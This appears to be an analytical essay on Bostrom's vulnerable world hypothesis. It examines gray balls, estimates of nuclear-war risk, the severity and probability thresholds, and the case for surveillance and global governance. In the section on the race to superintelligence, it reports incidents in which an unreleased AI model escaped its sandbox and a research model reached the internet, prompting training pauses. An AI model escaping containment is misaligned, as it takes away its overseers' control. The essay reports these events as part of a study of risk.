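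Kent's paper also illustrates how long mistakes can survive. Until 2015 it gave one of the limits as twice its correct value, though this didn't affect his argument.

### The race to build machine superintelligence

Bostrom suggests that a race to build machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could produce a real Type-2a vulnerability of the "Castle Bravissimo" kind. In unfavorable circumstances, the leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it was safe and giving up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. As with the bomb, holding back seems less worthwhile if a rival will go ahead anyway. But each new AI system could bring new dangers, so additional competitors might add to the total risk, unlike a second test of the same bomb.

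There is some evidence of this pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In November, Dario Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. California has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the company puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

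But both companies have also paused or delayed training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says that no incident prompted the delay and that six weeks is a long time when leading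 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continue, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes, and will make up for some of the lost time.

These pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent restraint, but they have been too short to show what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead. Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough and wants legislation. His reasons for continuing give a mixed result on the coordination test. His fear of authoritarian states points to Type-2a, because reliable coordination would remove it. But he also expects great benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely, so he might continue even without rivals. If he were wrong about safety, the resulting disaster would be closer to Type-0.

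## Placing gray balls, from nuclear weapons to unknown effects

A technology that creates none of the four vulnerabilities can still do a lot of harm, which makes it a gray ball. Bostrom mentions gray balls only three times in his article. Near the beginning, he describes them as "moderately harmful ones and mixed blessings". After the story of "easy nukes", he says of real nuclear fission that "we pulled out a gray ball that time". Much later, he calls restricting access to materials, instruments and infrastructure a great way to reduce some gray-ball threats, though it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, like glass, metal and batteries.

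Bostrom uses "gray" in different senses. "Moderately harmful" and "mixed blessings" describe a technology's effects. But he calls fission gray because the material for a bomb is hard to make, which is also why restricting access works. By that reasoning, a weapon able to kill hundreds of millions of people could be gray if few people could get the ingredients, even though the harm would not be moderate.

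Bostrom writes of "various shades of gray" but doesn't define them beyond a passing description, divide them into subtypes, or give a scale for measuring them. His typology doesn't cover them either, because all four definitions require civilizational devastation. We can still use its mechanisms to describe lesser harms. Software that lets a few criminals shut down a city's services resembles a Type-1 vulnerability, and the unexpected yield of Castle Bravo resembles Type-0. These comparisons explain how the harm comes about, but not how harmful the technology is.

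### Moderate harm, mixed effects and unknown effects

Because the article says so little about gray balls, readers have supplied their own meanings. The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) explains gray as "neutral" and reports that most of the balls are gray, whereas Bostrom thinks most of them have been white. FBK Magazine's *The dark side of scientific progress* (2023) stays closer to the article, with "moderately harmful or double-edged weapons". Some people might also call a ball gray because they don't know what it will do. Moderate harm, mixed effects and unknown effects are different, and a technology can have one without the others.

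Ransomware is an example of moderate harm. Bostrom mentions hackers who have cut off a city's vital services to extort money, and notes that such attacks are far less destructive than nuclear weapons.

Laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, could make nuclear energy slightly cheaper, but it could also make material for bombs easier to produce. Bostrom doubts that cheaper energy would make up for this, and thinks the world would probably be better off if enriching uranium became harder.

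A mixed technology has at least two quantities to report, its benefit and its harm, and the net effect alone can mislead. Suppose one technology saves 2 million lives a year and causes 1 million deaths, while another saves 1 million lives and causes no deaths. Both save a net 1 million lives a year, but the first is gray and the second is white. A third technology that causes 1 million deaths a year and saves nobody is also gray, although the world would be much better off without it.

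One of Bostrom's scenarios can illustrate an unknown effect. A leading laboratory publishes a biology paper, and a week later a blogger explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. On the day of publication, the paper might have looked harmless or even beneficial. Calling it gray because nobody was sure would confuse what we know about the technology with the effects it has.

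Bostrom's description of gray balls covers moderate harm and mixed effects but not unknown effects. His typology accounts for uncertainty partly through the hidden risks of Type-0, where FBK Magazine puts technologies whose dangers are "unknown or not well understood". But Type-0 applies only if the hidden risk leads to devastation by default. Most technologies with unknown effects will presumably turn out to be less dangerous than that, and the typology has no place for them until their effects are known.

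### Feeling for the color of a ball

Bostrom also addresses uncertainty when he amends the urn. He wants to recommend differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. This advice makes no sense if the color of every ball is a complete surprise, as in the original urn, so he gives the balls textures that hint at their colors.

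To see how much a ball's texture might reveal about its color, suppose an urn holds 800 white balls, 190 gray ones and 10 black ones. Five per cent of the white balls are rough, as are half of the gray and 90 per cent of the black. That makes 144 rough balls, of which 40 are white, 95 are gray and 9 are black.

| What the hand feels | White | Gray | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 19% | 1% |
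| A rough ball | 28% | 66% | 6% |
| A smooth ball | 89% | 11% | 0.1% |

A rough ball is most likely gray, but it also has a 6 per cent chance of being black, six times the chance before anyone felt its surface. That is surely the most important thing to know about it, so an honest description of an unknown ball gives the probability of each color.

Some balls are tied together with strings, so pulling one out can bring others with it. DNA synthesis machines are useful for research, but Bostrom advises people to think twice before accelerating them, because they could directly help someone make something much worse. Even a white ball could be tied to a black one, so a ball's color alone is a poor guide to whether we should pull it.

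In the amended urn, many people reach in at once, so if a scientist leaves a rough ball alone, someone else may take it. Bostrom thinks restraint can still be worthwhile. Work that doesn't make a discovery arrive sooner would be a waste of time anyway, and if the work does speed it up, holding back delays the discovery. Even a month's delay could matter when the technology is dangerous every month until defenses are ready.

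### Why nuclear weapons count as gray

Nuclear weapons are the only ball that Bostrom explicitly calls gray, and they are an awkward example. Fission is a mixed blessing because it also powers nuclear plants, but the harm the weapons could have done was far more than moderate. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, which he describes as more than enough to devastate civilization.

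Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one, partly because fissile material is scarce. This is a good reason to deny that nuclear weapons are a Type-1 vulnerability. It doesn't rule out Type-2a, because the superpowers had enough material to devastate civilization, and in a crisis each had some incentive to strike first. Taken literally, the definition of Type-2a might fit the real Cold War. Nuclear weapons are gray balls only if devastation was less than extremely likely, so to classify them we need to know how likely it was.

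People close to the events disagreed widely about the risk of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reportedly put it at 1 per cent. According to Bostrom, the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of nuclear war has always been very low.

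Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, tried to calculate the risk of nuclear war. He chose a starting probability for each route to war, then adjusted it for what happened, including the absence of nuclear war. For the Cuban crisis, he started at 21.3 per cent, halfway between Bundy's figure and the middle of Kennedy's range, and lowered this to 11.5 per cent because the crisis ended peacefully. He then assumed that all the other Cold War crises together were about as dangerous as a second Cuban crisis. After adjusting for their peaceful outcomes too, he put the chance of deliberate nuclear war arising from any of the crises at 14.3 per cent.

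Lundgren also considered accidents and false alarms, which he weighted by how easily leaders could have mistaken them for an attack. These added up to 100 units of risk, and he counted only one actual mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the warning bunker, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he had no hard evidence. Sunlight had triggered the sensors. Lundgren treats the incident as a failure of the Soviet command, which had relied on faulty technology and procedures. He thinks Petrov broke the rules by calling the alarm false, though one could also say Petrov was just doing his job.

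Lundgren's estimates depend heavily on the Petrov incident. He puts the chance of war from all the mishaps of the Cold War at 34.9 per cent with the incident and 14.6 per cent without it. For mishaps and crises combined, the chance is 44.3 per cent with the incident. Without it, the chance is about 27 per cent if we treat the two risks as independent.

Lundgren calls the 44.3 per cent the "incurred" risk because he based it on the crises and mishaps that actually occurred. His "expected" risk of 60.9 per cent also allows for more or fewer crises and mishaps, and for a conventional war turning nuclear. Bostrom cites Lundgren as putting the chance of avoiding nuclear war below 50 per cent. That matches the expected risk, but the incurred risk implies that the superpowers had about a 56 per cent chance.

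Both results depend heavily on Lundgren's assumptions. When he halved or doubled each of the main ones, choosing whichever change was more optimistic, the expected risk fell to 16.4 per cent. When he chose the more pessimistic changes, it rose to 94.7 per cent, just short of the 95 per cent used earlier as an example of the probability line. He also left out several routes to war, such as a surprise attack in peacetime and a launch by an unauthorized person. An unauthorized launch was a real possibility in August 1991, when, according to Bostrom, the leaders of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

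Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* makes a more basic objection to such calculations. It argues that Bayesian reasoning, the method Lundgren uses, can help people revise their own estimates, but that there is no way to choose between different people's estimates or combine them. Lundgren's starting point for the Cuban crisis is such a combination, the average of two officials' impressions. The objection seems too strong if it means that every guess is as good as any other, because evidence can count against some guesses. But it is a good reason not to treat that average as a measurement.

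More recent forecasts are much lower. In Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimates were 5 per cent for the experts and 1 per cent for the superforecasters. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) gives the same medians in the abstract of a seminar on forecasting. The yearly figures for these forecasts in the table assume a period of about 21 years.

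| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | War from the Cuban missile crisis | 33–50% | – |
| Bundy | War from the Cuban missile crisis | 1% | – |
| Lundgren, incurred risk | Nuclear war in the 44 years of the Cold War | 44% | 1.3% |
| Lundgren, expected risk | Nuclear war in the 44 years of the Cold War | 61% | 2.1% |
| Experts | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.2% |
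| Superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The forecasts don't refute Lundgren, because they cover a different period and only large nuclear wars. But none of these figures is the probability of civilizational devastation. Ten million deaths is less than a hundredth of the toll that would meet the death criterion today. During the Cold War, when the population averaged about 3.9 billion by Lundgren's estimate, the criterion required 585 million deaths. Lundgren considers one war that kills 300 million people, too few to meet the death criterion, and another that kills 3 billion because smoke blocks the sunlight and crops fail. If half of all possible nuclear wars had been bad enough to count as devastation, his expected risk of 61 per cent would fall to 30 per cent.

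Nuclear weapons are therefore gray under the probability line, even on Lundgren's main estimates. But they would also be gray if Waltz and Mueller were right that the risk is tiny. Hellman, who applies engineering risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, argues that even very crude estimates can be useful. He would accept a one in 100 million chance of deterrence failing each year. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, the risk of a nuclear war during a child's 80-year life would be about 55 per cent.

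How mixed a blessing nuclear weapons were depends partly on whether they prevented other wars. Lundgren calculates that without them we should have expected 1.34 conventional world wars since 1945. He estimates that they averted about 2.1 such wars for each nuclear war they risked. He thinks this was a bad trade, because a nuclear war could easily be more than five times as destructive as a conventional world war. He attributes the long peace entirely to nuclear deterrence, so the trade was even worse if the peace had other causes.

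### Luck in the outcome

Calling fission a gray ball may reflect how the Cold War turned out rather than how great the risk was. If the Cold War had ended in nuclear war, survivors would hardly have used that label. If a hundred Cold Wars each had a 61 per cent chance of nuclear war, about 39 would end without one, and people in those worlds could say that they had drawn a gray ball. If the chance were 1 per cent, people in about 99 worlds could say the same.

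A peaceful outcome is still some evidence that the risk was low. Suppose we start with two estimates of the chance of war in the Cuban crisis, Kennedy's of about 42 per cent and Bundy's of 1 per cent, and think each equally likely to be right. After the crisis ends without war, we should think Kennedy's estimate 37 per cent likely to be right and Bundy's 63 per cent. That change is too modest to settle the argument between them.

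The timing of the crises was also lucky. The last serious Cold War crisis Lundgren counts was in 1973. He reckons that from about 1976 the superpowers were under growing pressure to launch on warning, which means firing back before the enemy's missiles land. This left leaders 15 minutes or less to recognize a false alarm. He estimates that a crisis like the Cuban one had a 14.1 per cent chance of causing nuclear war before this change, and would have had a 36.9 per cent chance after it.

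The label could also mislead in the other direction. If a technology had a 5 per cent chance of devastating civilization and did so, the survivors might conclude that it had been a black ball. Yet devastation was not the default outcome, and the same technology would usually have been gray. Anyone classifying a past technology should therefore estimate the risk people ran rather than infer the color from what happened.

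### Colors that depend on time and population

A ball's color can also change after someone has drawn it. Protective technology can end a period of vulnerability. Bostrom adds that technological regress can also end it, if the regress is so deep that nobody can make the dangerous thing any more. In "easy nukes", regress might not be enough, because existing bombs could outlast the ability to make new ones.

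Nuclear weapons became less dangerous in one respect when missile submarines made a first strike less attractive. They became more dangerous when the superpowers moved towards launching on warning, and better sensors may now be making submarines and other deterrents easier to find. Because the danger changed while the physics of fission did not, an assessment of how dangerous nuclear weapons are should give a date and state which other technologies and military procedures it assumes.

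It also needs a population, as the European conquests overseas showed. Bostrom also gives a much older case. He thinks the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive Neanderthals and Denisovans to extinction.

If a technology today killed 90 per cent of a nation of 40 million, 36 million people would die, or about 0.4 per cent of the world population. The technology would still be gray by Bostrom's worldwide measure.

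Bostrom finds technology's effect on other animals harder to assess than its effect on people, because of factory farming. Someone who gave animals much weight might see many of Bostrom's white balls as gray.

### Mapping the urn in advance

Textures give only hints about what is in the urn, and Ćirković, writing in *Global Policy* in 2025, proposes mapping its contents. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as an essentially random process and relies on surveillance and policing to deal with whatever comes out. Ćirković would have researchers map the possible technologies and the connections between them, much as the "tech tree" in a strategy game shows which inventions lead to which. They could then identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's policies, and admits that it could count as part of Bostrom's advice to do more risk assessment.

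Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car. No mechanic knows all of a modern car's tens of thousands of parts in detail, but a good mechanic knows enough to repair it: what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. He thinks a rough map of technology could be similarly useful. Engineers already study what known physics would allow long before anybody can build it. Aerospace researchers have also tested ways to rank options by several conflicting criteria when the information is imprecise.

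One weakness of the comparison is that mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down, while nobody has comparable experience with technologies that don't exist yet, let alone ones that destroy civilizations.

Ćirković considers the objection that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map. If nobody has predicted a technology, its links to what we know now are probably weak. Some threats might also work through society rather than through physical destruction. He imagines advances in neurotechnology that distort public debate far more than deepfakes do, which would be extremely hard to model. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte said we would never learn the chemical composition of distant stars, and Orville Wright said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that the burden of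 proof lies on the skeptic.

He concedes that these examples don't show that the map is feasible. They are also a selection of predictions that failed, and it would be easy to list projects that experts thought possible but nobody has achieved. A skeptic can doubt that governments should rely on mapping without proving that it is impossible.

A map that assigned each technology a fixed color would also go out of date, because colors depend on what else people have invented. It would have to cover combinations, and a thousand technologies form almost half a million pairs. Hidden risks would be easy to miss, since even the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked lithium-7's contribution to the yield of a single bomb.

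A good map could also be dangerous because, as Bostrom notes, risk assessment can increase a risk by producing information that helps people do harm. A complete map of the black balls would be very useful to the apocalyptic residual, and its makers would face Szilard's problem of warning people about a discovery without spreading it. Partial maps may be safer as well as easier to make. Bostrom's advice not to work on laser isotope separation, for instance, depends only on knowing where one branch of research leads.

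## Checking whether a yes-or-no verdict remains

Anyone mapping the urn would have to give each technology one of the few labels in Bostrom's scheme. They would compare the damage it could do with the severity line, check whether it fits any of the four types, and call it a gray ball if it is harmful but fits none. Most of the quantities they would consider vary continuously, such as how hard a weapon is to make or how large a saving would tempt half the population. The final label doesn't record these differences in degree, so "gray" covers both ransomware and a technology that would kill a billion people.

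### Where the scheme draws its lines

Two thresholds, one for severity and one for probability, determine whether a technology is labeled a black ball. The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) adds a third threshold for the urn as a whole. The hypothesis is true if the urn contains "at least one black ball" and false if it contains none.

The severity line and the probability line fit into a single condition. Let L be the share of humanity that a technology kills if people discover it while the world is still in the semi-anarchic default condition. If we leave out economic losses and again use 95 per cent as the example for "extremely likely", a technology is a black ball when:

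P(L ≥ 15%) ≥ 95%

The four types are four ways this probability can become high. They use graded information well. In a Type-1 vulnerability, for example, greater destructiveness can make up for a technology being harder to use. But a technology still either meets the condition or doesn't. A fifth type would add another way to meet it, but no answer between yes and no. Harmful technologies that don't meet it are all gray, however close they come. The yes-or-no verdict therefore remains, though the typology makes it harder to notice.

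The definitions of Type-2a and Type-2b are looser because they omit the words "extremely likely", but they still don't allow for degrees of vulnerability. Taken literally, Type-2a could include both a 2 per cent chance of devastation and a 99 per cent chance, with no distinction between them.

Cases near the lines can change color with a modest change in harm, as with the bombs that made a gray ball at 370 expected attacks and a black one at 450. The yes-or-no verdict on the whole urn can hide even larger differences. Suppose two urns each hold 10,000 balls, and people draw 100 balls a century at random. One urn has a single black ball and the other has 50. The chance of drawing a black ball in the next century is 1 per cent for the first urn and about 40 per cent for the second. The VWH is true of both, because it only says that people will reach the dangerous capabilities "at some point".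 For someone deciding what to do this century, the number of black balls is much more useful to know than whether the VWH is true.

### Three technologies compared

Three invented technologies illustrate the effect of the severity and probability lines. Each either kills the stated share of humanity or does no harm, and the deaths are the only damage. Technology B could cross the line if it also caused injuries and ruined cities. The death counts are for a population of 8.3 billion.

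| Technology | Chance of the catastrophe | Deaths if it happens | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% of humanity (1.66 billion) | 2% (166 million) | Gray |
| B | 95% | 14% of humanity (1.16 billion) | 13.3% (1.10 billion) | Gray |
| C | 95% | 16% of humanity (1.33 billion) | 15.2% (1.26 billion) | Black |

Technology B is nearly as bad as C. A catastrophe is just as likely with B as with C, and C's expected loss is only about 14 per cent larger. B's expected loss is more than six times A's, yet B gets the same verdict as A.

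A and B are also gray for different reasons, which the word "gray" doesn't distinguish. A's catastrophe is bad enough to count as devastation but too unlikely, while B's is likely enough but not quite bad enough. A government facing A would mainly want to know whether it could reduce the 10 per cent chance further, whereas one facing B should expect more than a billion deaths and start preparing for them.

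The chance of civilizational devastation is 95 per cent for C, 10 per cent for A and zero for B, so ranking by that chance instead of by expected loss makes A more dangerous than B. This ranking would make sense if something special happened at a loss of 15 per cent, for example if civilization always recovered from smaller losses and never from larger ones, but Bostrom doesn't claim this. He stipulates the line because he needs an outcome bad enough to justify drastic measures, and most people would surely consider 1.16 billion deaths bad enough.

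Moving the lines changes which technologies are black. If the severity line were 10 per cent, B and C would both be black. If it were 18 per cent, none of the three would be black. If we kept the severity line at 15 per cent but lowered the probability line to 10 per cent, A and C would be black. B would then be the only gray ball, although it has the second-largest expected loss.

### Results of the three tests

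The test of size compares two equally easy and equally tempting technologies, one leading to ten million deaths and the other to a billion. If those are deaths per incident, the typology passes. It would take two incidents with the deadlier technology to cross the severity line and 125 with the other, so the deadlier one is much more likely to create a Type-1 vulnerability.

If the two technologies kill ten million and a billion people in total, neither creates a vulnerability, and they can differ only in their shade of gray. The one that kills a billion is presumably darker. But Bostrom provides no scale, so two people who both said "dark gray" could have very different death tolls in mind. The scheme passes this version of the test only weakly, because it allows for the distinction but doesn't define it.

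The scheme does worse when two technologies would cause the same damage but differ in how likely they are to cause it. A 2 per cent chance of devastation and a 40 per cent chance both fall below the probability threshold. Shades of gray don't help much either, because "moderately harmful" and "mixed blessings" describe a technology's effects but not how likely they are.

The difference does matter when we combine many technologies. Six independent technologies with a 40 per cent chance each would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one devastation, but it would take 149 with a 2 per cent chance each to reach the same figure. As with Manheim's fragile systems, the VWH could be true because of the six technologies together. The scheme's verdict on the whole urn can therefore depend on likelihood, even though its verdict on each ball doesn't reflect the difference.

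The most demanding test is whether such differences still count after the verdict. For A and B they don't, because nobody could tell from the word "gray" that their expected deaths differ sixfold. Likewise, C and a technology certain to kill everybody are both black, although the second would kill more than six times as many people and end the human species.

### What depends on the verdict

This loss of information matters because Bostrom connects the verdict to policy. He argues that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect civilization against a wide range of vulnerabilities. He calls this a considerable reason to bring them about, with a strength "roughly proportional to the probability" that the VWH is true.

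The measures could be extreme. In the "High-tech Panopticon", Bostrom's example of intensive surveillance, everybody wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings for suspicious activity in real time, and officers can question the wearer or send the police. Misjudging whether a technology calls for this surveillance would be very harmful, whether the world adopted it needlessly or refused it when it was needed.

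Under the rule of proportion, somebody who thinks the VWH 20 per cent likely has about twice as strong a reason for these measures as somebody who thinks it 10 per cent likely, but both are estimating the probability of a yes-or-no claim. Each row of the table describes a person's beliefs about the worst ball in the urn, and we assume all the others are harmless.

| Belief about the worst ball | Probability that the VWH is true | Expected deaths |
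|---|---|---|
| It is certainly B | 0% | 1.10 billion |
| It is equally likely to be B or C | 50% | 1.18 billion |
| It is certainly C | 100% | 1.26 billion |
| 10% likely to be C, otherwise harmless | 10% | 126 million |
| 10% likely to kill everybody for certain, otherwise harmless | 10% | 830 million |

Expected deaths rise by about 14 per cent between the first row and the third, while the reason for surveillance and global governance goes from nothing to full strength. The reason is equally strong in the last two rows, although expected deaths are more than six times higher in one than in the other. Bostrom writes "roughly", so he may not have meant the rule to cover such cases. But a reason to prevent harm should depend on how much harm there is and how much of it the measures would prevent.

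Technology A's 10 per cent chance may describe our ignorance of a physical fact, as in the version of "Castle Bravissimo" where the atmosphere either can ignite or can't. In that case A is 10 per cent likely to be a black ball, so it makes the VWH more probable and gives some support to stronger governance. If the 10 per cent instead describes how often people would misuse A in a world we understand well, A is certainly gray and doesn't make the VWH any more probable.

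B is a harder case because its estimated death toll falls below the severity line. We could say that nobody knows a death toll so exactly. If the estimates of 14 per cent for B and 16 per cent for C each have a standard deviation of two percentage points, B has a 31 per cent chance of a true toll above 15 per cent, and C has a 69 per cent chance. Those figures are more sensible than zero and 100 per cent, but they still make the reason for drastic measures more than twice as strong for C as for B. Another odd result is that if we learned that B's toll was exactly 14 per cent, we would no longer have any reason to take drastic measures against it.

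The severity line also affects what kind of global institution the argument supports. Bostrom says that concern about the VWH favors institutions that can solve coordination problems when failure would mean civilizational devastation, even if they can't make states cooperate on other matters. That limit may appeal to anyone who fears world government, but an institution strictly bound by it would have no authority over B, which would very probably kill more than a billion people.

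Debates about surveillance usually weigh privacy against protection from small terrorist attacks, and Bostrom wants to add a different reason for surveillance. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and the severity line is roughly 400,000 times higher. He can reasonably set ordinary terrorism aside, since others already discuss it at length. But an attack that killed 100 million people would also fall below the line, and few debates about surveillance consider anything so large.

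### The case for a yes-or-no hypothesis

A defender of the scheme can first point out that a hypothesis has to be true or false. Sea level varies continuously, but the claim that it will rise by more than a meter this century is still either true or false, and nobody considers the claim confused. The VWH is the same kind of claim about the future of technology, and people can hold it with any degree of confidence.

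This fully answers the objection that Bostrom made a logical mistake by drawing lines on a continuous scale, but it doesn't address the complaint about B and C, which is about what the true-or-false claim leaves out. For example, a coastal engineer who knows only that the sea will rise by less than a meter still needs to know whether it will rise by 5 centimeters or 95.

It is also doubtful that anyone could learn the answer in time. Nielsen notes that we can't test the VWH in the usual way because it concerns all possible future technologies. Somebody could refute the friendlier alternative by inventing a cheap technology that wiped us out, but that would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The hypothesis is also most important before anything like that happens. People therefore have to act on a probability, which makes it more important to choose carefully what the probability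 is about.

The defender also argues that anyone can change the threshold. Bostrom does so himself with the existential version of the VWH, and a reader could state one hypothesis for a loss of 5 per cent of humanity, another for 10 per cent, and so on.

I think this is the best of the replies, because it can recover information that a single verdict loses. B is black at severity lines of 5 and 10 per cent and gray at 15, which shows roughly how terrible it is. But the reply works only if people report the results for several lines. Varying the probability line would also help, since A is gray at every severity line as long as "extremely likely" means 95 per cent. Reporting all these results would come close to replacing the verdict with a continuous description of possible losses.

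Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, grades outcomes without using a single number, describing a spectrum of threats of human origin that could cause anything from civilizational collapse to human extinction. A spectrum distinguishes better among the worst cases, but it still needs a lower end, so somebody would have to decide what counts as collapse. The word "could" sets no minimum likelihood, so a 10 per cent chance of collapse would presumably belong on the spectrum, although it would not be enough for a black ball under the VWH.

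The remedies in Bostrom's article allow for more degrees than the diagnosis does. According to the VWH, devastation is extremely likely unless civilization "sufficiently exits" the semi-anarchic default condition, and Bostrom explains in a note that anarchy is a matter of degree. A world could reduce it a little or a lot, among states and within them.

Even the Panopticon has milder forms. Bostrom suggests that only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear the device. He also considers building a surveillance system in advance but using it well below its full capacity. He thinks this would already take the world out of one dimension of the semi-anarchic default condition. He admits that such a system would make oppression more likely even on standby, because somebody might later turn it on for the wrong reasons.

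These degrees limit the practical harm of a yes-or-no verdict, because a black ball doesn't always require the most extreme response. But they don't help decide how to respond to a gray one. The word "sufficiently" also adds another threshold, since a given amount of policing either is or isn't enough to prevent the catastrophe.

In the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, one commenter argues that the world could not leave the default condition gradually, because everyone outside a growing center of power would feel threatened and attack it. Another, who had expected a gradual exit, partly agrees but concludes that the world can get better at coordinating without building a world government. The European Union and the Montreal Protocol are some evidence for the second view, though neither had to stop a great power from doing something it considered vital to its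 security.

Bostrom's practical advice also depends less on the verdict than his larger argument does. He suggests starting with partial solutions in areas where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, these include tracking important materials and equipment, checking suppliers' customers more carefully, and better protecting whistleblowers. Most of these measures would help against B as much as against C. Differential technological development also relies on comparing technologies, so nobody has to decide whether one is black before slowing it down.

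Bostrom also declines to say whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be good all things considered. He lists some of the dangers: despots could protect themselves from rebellion, people with unpopular beliefs could lose their anonymity, and a captured world government might never allow political progress again. The VWH is one reason to support these measures, but it has to be weighed against many others, so a person could accept it completely and still oppose the Panopticon.

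This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Bostrom would impose a police state as soon as he saw a black ball, but it only limits the objection from degrees. The reason he adds to the debate still depends on how probable a yes-or-no claim is, even when people weigh other reasons against it. He also warns that partial measures cover only some scenarios and may be temporary, and that fundamental changes in policing and governance may be the only general protection.

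### Critics and their replies

Many readers have paid more attention to the extreme remedies than to these qualifications. A commenter in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* reads the Panopticon as an extreme hypothetical and predicts that the media will report it as a recommendation, partly because Bostrom estimates its cost. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

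*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attributes to Bostrom the view that even a small credence in the vulnerable world hypothesis requires continuous surveillance of everyone on Earth. Readers who defended him replied that his claim is much narrower. He says that if a single malicious use of a biological black ball could kill billions, no state could be allowed to go without such controls. His rule of proportion supports this reply, because it implies that a small credence gives only a small reason for such surveillance.

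The essay's author admitted to some loose wording but pointed to the article's summary of policy implications, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with black balls of this type would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. The author thought that cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could work instead of surveillance. A defender answered that assuming the ball is black already means assuming that such equipment won't save civilization by default.

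The defenders are right about what Bostrom claims, but their last answer shows a problem with arguing about the ball's color. The main practical question about an engineered pathogen is whether vaccines would be enough, and anyone who starts by calling the pathogen a black ball has assumed an answer. It would be more useful to ask how many deaths a vaccine would prevent, and how soon, than whether the ball was black before the vaccine arrived.

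*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also contains an example of how the opposite verdict can mislead. It considers both possibilities and argues that if the VWH is false, the urn has no black balls, so we can expect technology to remain as beneficial as it has been, with no risk of ruin that would greatly change the average.

The VWH can be false even when devastation is more likely than not. Suppose the urn contains seven independent technologies like A, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing 20 per cent of humanity. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 52 per cent. None of the seven is a black ball, and 52 per cent is not "extremely likely" for the whole set either, so the VWH is false.

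Bostrom takes losses below the threshold of 15 per cent of the world population much more seriously when governments cause them. He lists historical atrocities, many committed by states against their own people, and concedes that none quite reached that threshold. He still treats them as strong evidence that a global surveillance state would be dangerous. He is right to, but by the same reasoning a technology that killed 14 per cent of humanity should not count as safe.

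In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) applies the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". He worries that people reason badly about policy when they concentrate on extreme but very unlikely outcomes. Some extreme scenarios call for more governance and others for less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He also thinks anyone who looks for new benefits of strong governance should look equally hard for new dangers. He suggests improving governance so that people can gain more of the benefits with fewer drawbacks.

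Hanson acknowledges that Bostrom doesn't claim the world is vulnerable, and Bostrom can reply that he leaves the weighing to others. But Hanson's worry remains, because the 15 per cent threshold directs attention to the kind of case he distrusts. A continuous measure would also have to include extreme cases, but it would set them beside smaller catastrophes, about which people have more evidence.

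Hanson also asks for evidence that guns, germs, computer hacking and other technologies are making it easier for small groups to do great damage. Many people say they are, but he has not seen anyone show this with data. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rises extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. One reader replied that someone who steals a weapon doesn't have to pay what it cost to build.

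The lack of a trend is useful evidence against a gradual slide towards a Type-1 vulnerability, but weaker evidence against a sudden one. In the world of "easy nukes", a graph of the damage done by lone attackers would have looked reassuring until somebody published Szilard's method. Such data could help people estimate how likely various losses are, but they can't show that the urn has no black ball.

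Another objection is that the urn metaphor makes disaster seem inevitable. The commenter who raises it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* grants that Bostrom doesn't say this, but fears that people will conclude it from the metaphor and restrict science more than they need to. The fear has some basis, since Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". But he denies that devastation must follow, because the world might have stabilized by then.

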